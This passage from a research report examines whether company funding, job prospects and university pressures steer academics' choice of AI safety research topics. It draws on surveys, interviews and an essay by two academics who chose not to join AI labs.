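The matching 3% could mean that working for a company doesn't change what researchers worry about, but the shares would also match if companies had influenced academics and their own staff equally. Karanam leans towards something like the second explanation, taking the similarity as a sign that talk of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology in Silicon Valley to the mainstream. Frequent moves between universities and companies could also make the two groups alike. A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show what either group thought before.

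Respondents outside universities and research organisations probably gave around 850 of the answers, so the 3.4% also represents only about 29 people. With so few people, the true share could easily be a percentage point higher or lower, which is a large difference for such a small figure.

In the 2022 survey, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, so the low share doesn't mean that the other 97% dismiss the danger. A researcher can believe this and still worry more about misinformation. More importantly for the case against companies, what researchers worry about doesn't necessarily determine what they study. Of two people equally afraid of extinction, one may work on a prompt-injection filter and the other on a mathematical theory of agents, and their employers may have a lot to do with that difference.

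The biggest gap in the table, 24 points, is on the question about companies. People in industry may see the influence firsthand and find it less harmful than academics imagine, or they may not want to think badly of their employers.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The report does not give a response rate.

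Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are all consistent with about 160 people answering that part, perhaps a third of all respondents, and they were presumably the most interested. About two-thirds of them said that ethics and safety were relevant or very relevant to their own research, and 58% were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. This fits the earlier evidence that scarcity limits what academics can study, but it doesn't show what they would study with more money.

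The chapter, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, lists company involvement as an open problem. Universities are a natural place for this work because they have no duty to shareholders, but they don't build the leading models. The chapter leaves open whether partnerships with companies could make up for that or would create too large a conflict of interest.

One respondent complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". The job market may be pulling these students away from important problems, or they may disagree with their teacher about what the world needs. The respondent didn't say in this comment where they went to work.

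### Universities and public funders push too

The interviews by Berman and colleagues show in more detail how academics come to do research that suits companies. Between May 2022 and March 2023, they spoke to 90 academics, 30 each in the United States, Britain and Australia. All belonged to university research networks with "AI" in their branding, two networks in each country. The interviewers asked about research goals, career progression, teaching and funding, then sorted the answers into themes, some taken from earlier research on industry influence and others that emerged from the interviews.

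According to the interviewees, public funders and universities give academics good reasons to work with companies before any company offers them money. National funders want research with "impact", which in practice they often take to mean applied work with partners outside the university. A network's public funding may depend on how many partnerships with companies it arranges, and an academic's promotion may depend on bringing such partnerships in.

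Insecure jobs add to the pressure. Interviewees described having to move between universities and companies as work became available. Someone on a two-year contract may soon need a job at a company, so she has a reason to keep her research interesting to companies even if she would rather stay in academia. A professor with a permanent post can ignore a company more easily, though he may still need its money to pay his students.

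One academic in the humanities and social sciences came close to describing steering as this report defines it. The person said they would look more like a traditional humanities scholar if they were free to follow their own interests. Instead, they had made "a pragmatic choice" to build a career that the university would recognise and a research agenda that could win funding. This is direct testimony about what someone would otherwise have studied, which we cannot get from publication counts. But the person attributed the choice to the university and the need for funding, not to a particular company, so a rule against company grants would have left much of that pressure in place.

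Another interviewee said that national funders were withdrawing from the humanities while some of the world's biggest corporations were saying they needed AI ethicists, so humanities researchers began to call themselves AI ethics or social responsibility researchers. If this account is right, company demand drew academics towards ethics, whereas the fourth premise (that ties favour product-relevant defences) implies that they would leave it. Companies may have wanted ethicists mainly to help their own reputations, but research on a subject such as hiring tools still isn't work on product defences.

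Several interviewees worried more about losing companies' interest than about any threat it posed. They feared that hype from the media and from research networks like their own would lead companies to expect too much and then withdraw support. Others said they had adjusted their research agendas to match what industry wanted, and some of them saw a risk that this would stifle promising lines of work.

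Academics who wanted to resist company influence seldom turned companies away. Some argued against narrow definitions of AI, so that more kinds of research would qualify for support. Others kept their projects but described them in terms that companies would like. Ines, for example, could present her interpretability work as a step towards detecting prompt injections, then spend the grant on the research she had planned.

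This tactic makes publication data harder to interpret, because a classification based on abstracts could show academics moving towards companies' interests when they had changed only their wording. But the wording can also commit them to different work. If the funder expects a working detector by the end of the year, Ines will have to build one, and her original project may have to wait.

The study's sample may not be representative, because networks with AI in their names may attract people who already deal with companies, and interviewees helped to recruit other interviewees. The published summary uses "several" instead of giving the number of people who held a view, so it is evidence that these pressures exist but not of how common they are. The study also covers academics from many disciplines, and a computer scientist working on model safety may have more bargaining power than a humanities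 scholar. The finding about the role of public funders is still important, because someone looking only for company money would miss it.

### Two academics who said no

Some academics resist moving to AI companies. In September 2026, Chandar and Frazier (2026) explained their decision to stay in academia in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, published on the legal and policy site Lawfare. Friends and colleagues had left academic posts, including at their own universities, Stanford and Texas. Chandar and Frazier argue that as AI companies draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. They call the place where this expertise is collecting the "Silicon Tower".

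They also write that staff at the leading labs use models months ahead of anything the public can get. They say AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour by the typical OpenAI researcher. An academic who turns down a company job may therefore keep the freedom to choose a problem but have to work on it more slowly and with an older model.

The essay is testimony from two people, and those who accept company jobs are less likely to write about their choice. It does show that some academics don't want a company career, so not all of them shape their research around getting hired. The essay is mainly about universities losing people, which the data on career moves support. It offers less evidence on whether those who stay choose different topics.

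### Asking safety researchers about their own choices

Surveys of safety researchers have covered related topics, but have not directly asked how internships, affiliations and company resources shape research. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers in industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical AI reliability and security research by importance and ease of making progress. It warns that without such a ranking, funders and newcomers may focus on the most visible labs or the prevailing approaches, and crowd out lesser-known but more valuable work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, about their beliefs and which arguments changed their minds.

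A researcher can rate one area as the most important and work on another, for good or bad reasons. A survey like *Expert Survey* could measure this difference by also asking people what they were working on, what they would work on with five years of unrestricted money, and which companies they had worked for or applied to. If academics who hoped for company jobs were much more likely than others to be working on something they rated as unimportant, that would be some evidence that the prospect of those jobs steers research. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people who care less about importance may also be more interested in company jobs.

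Even a well-designed survey depends on people knowing why they chose a topic. Ines might sincerely say that she works on prompt injection because it fascinates her. But her interest began during a summer when her supervisor brought her new examples every week, and a different supervisor might have interested her just as much in something else. She may also prefer to cite scientific curiosity rather than salary. People can also overestimate a company's influence. An academic who resents a company may blame it for a change of topic that he would have made anyway because his old project had stopped working.

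The share of researchers who worry about company influence does not measure how much influence companies have. Nearly all researchers might call that influence excessive if they had heard that companies changed the topics of a few prominent academics, while far fewer might complain if companies had changed the topics of most academics and those academics enjoyed the new work.
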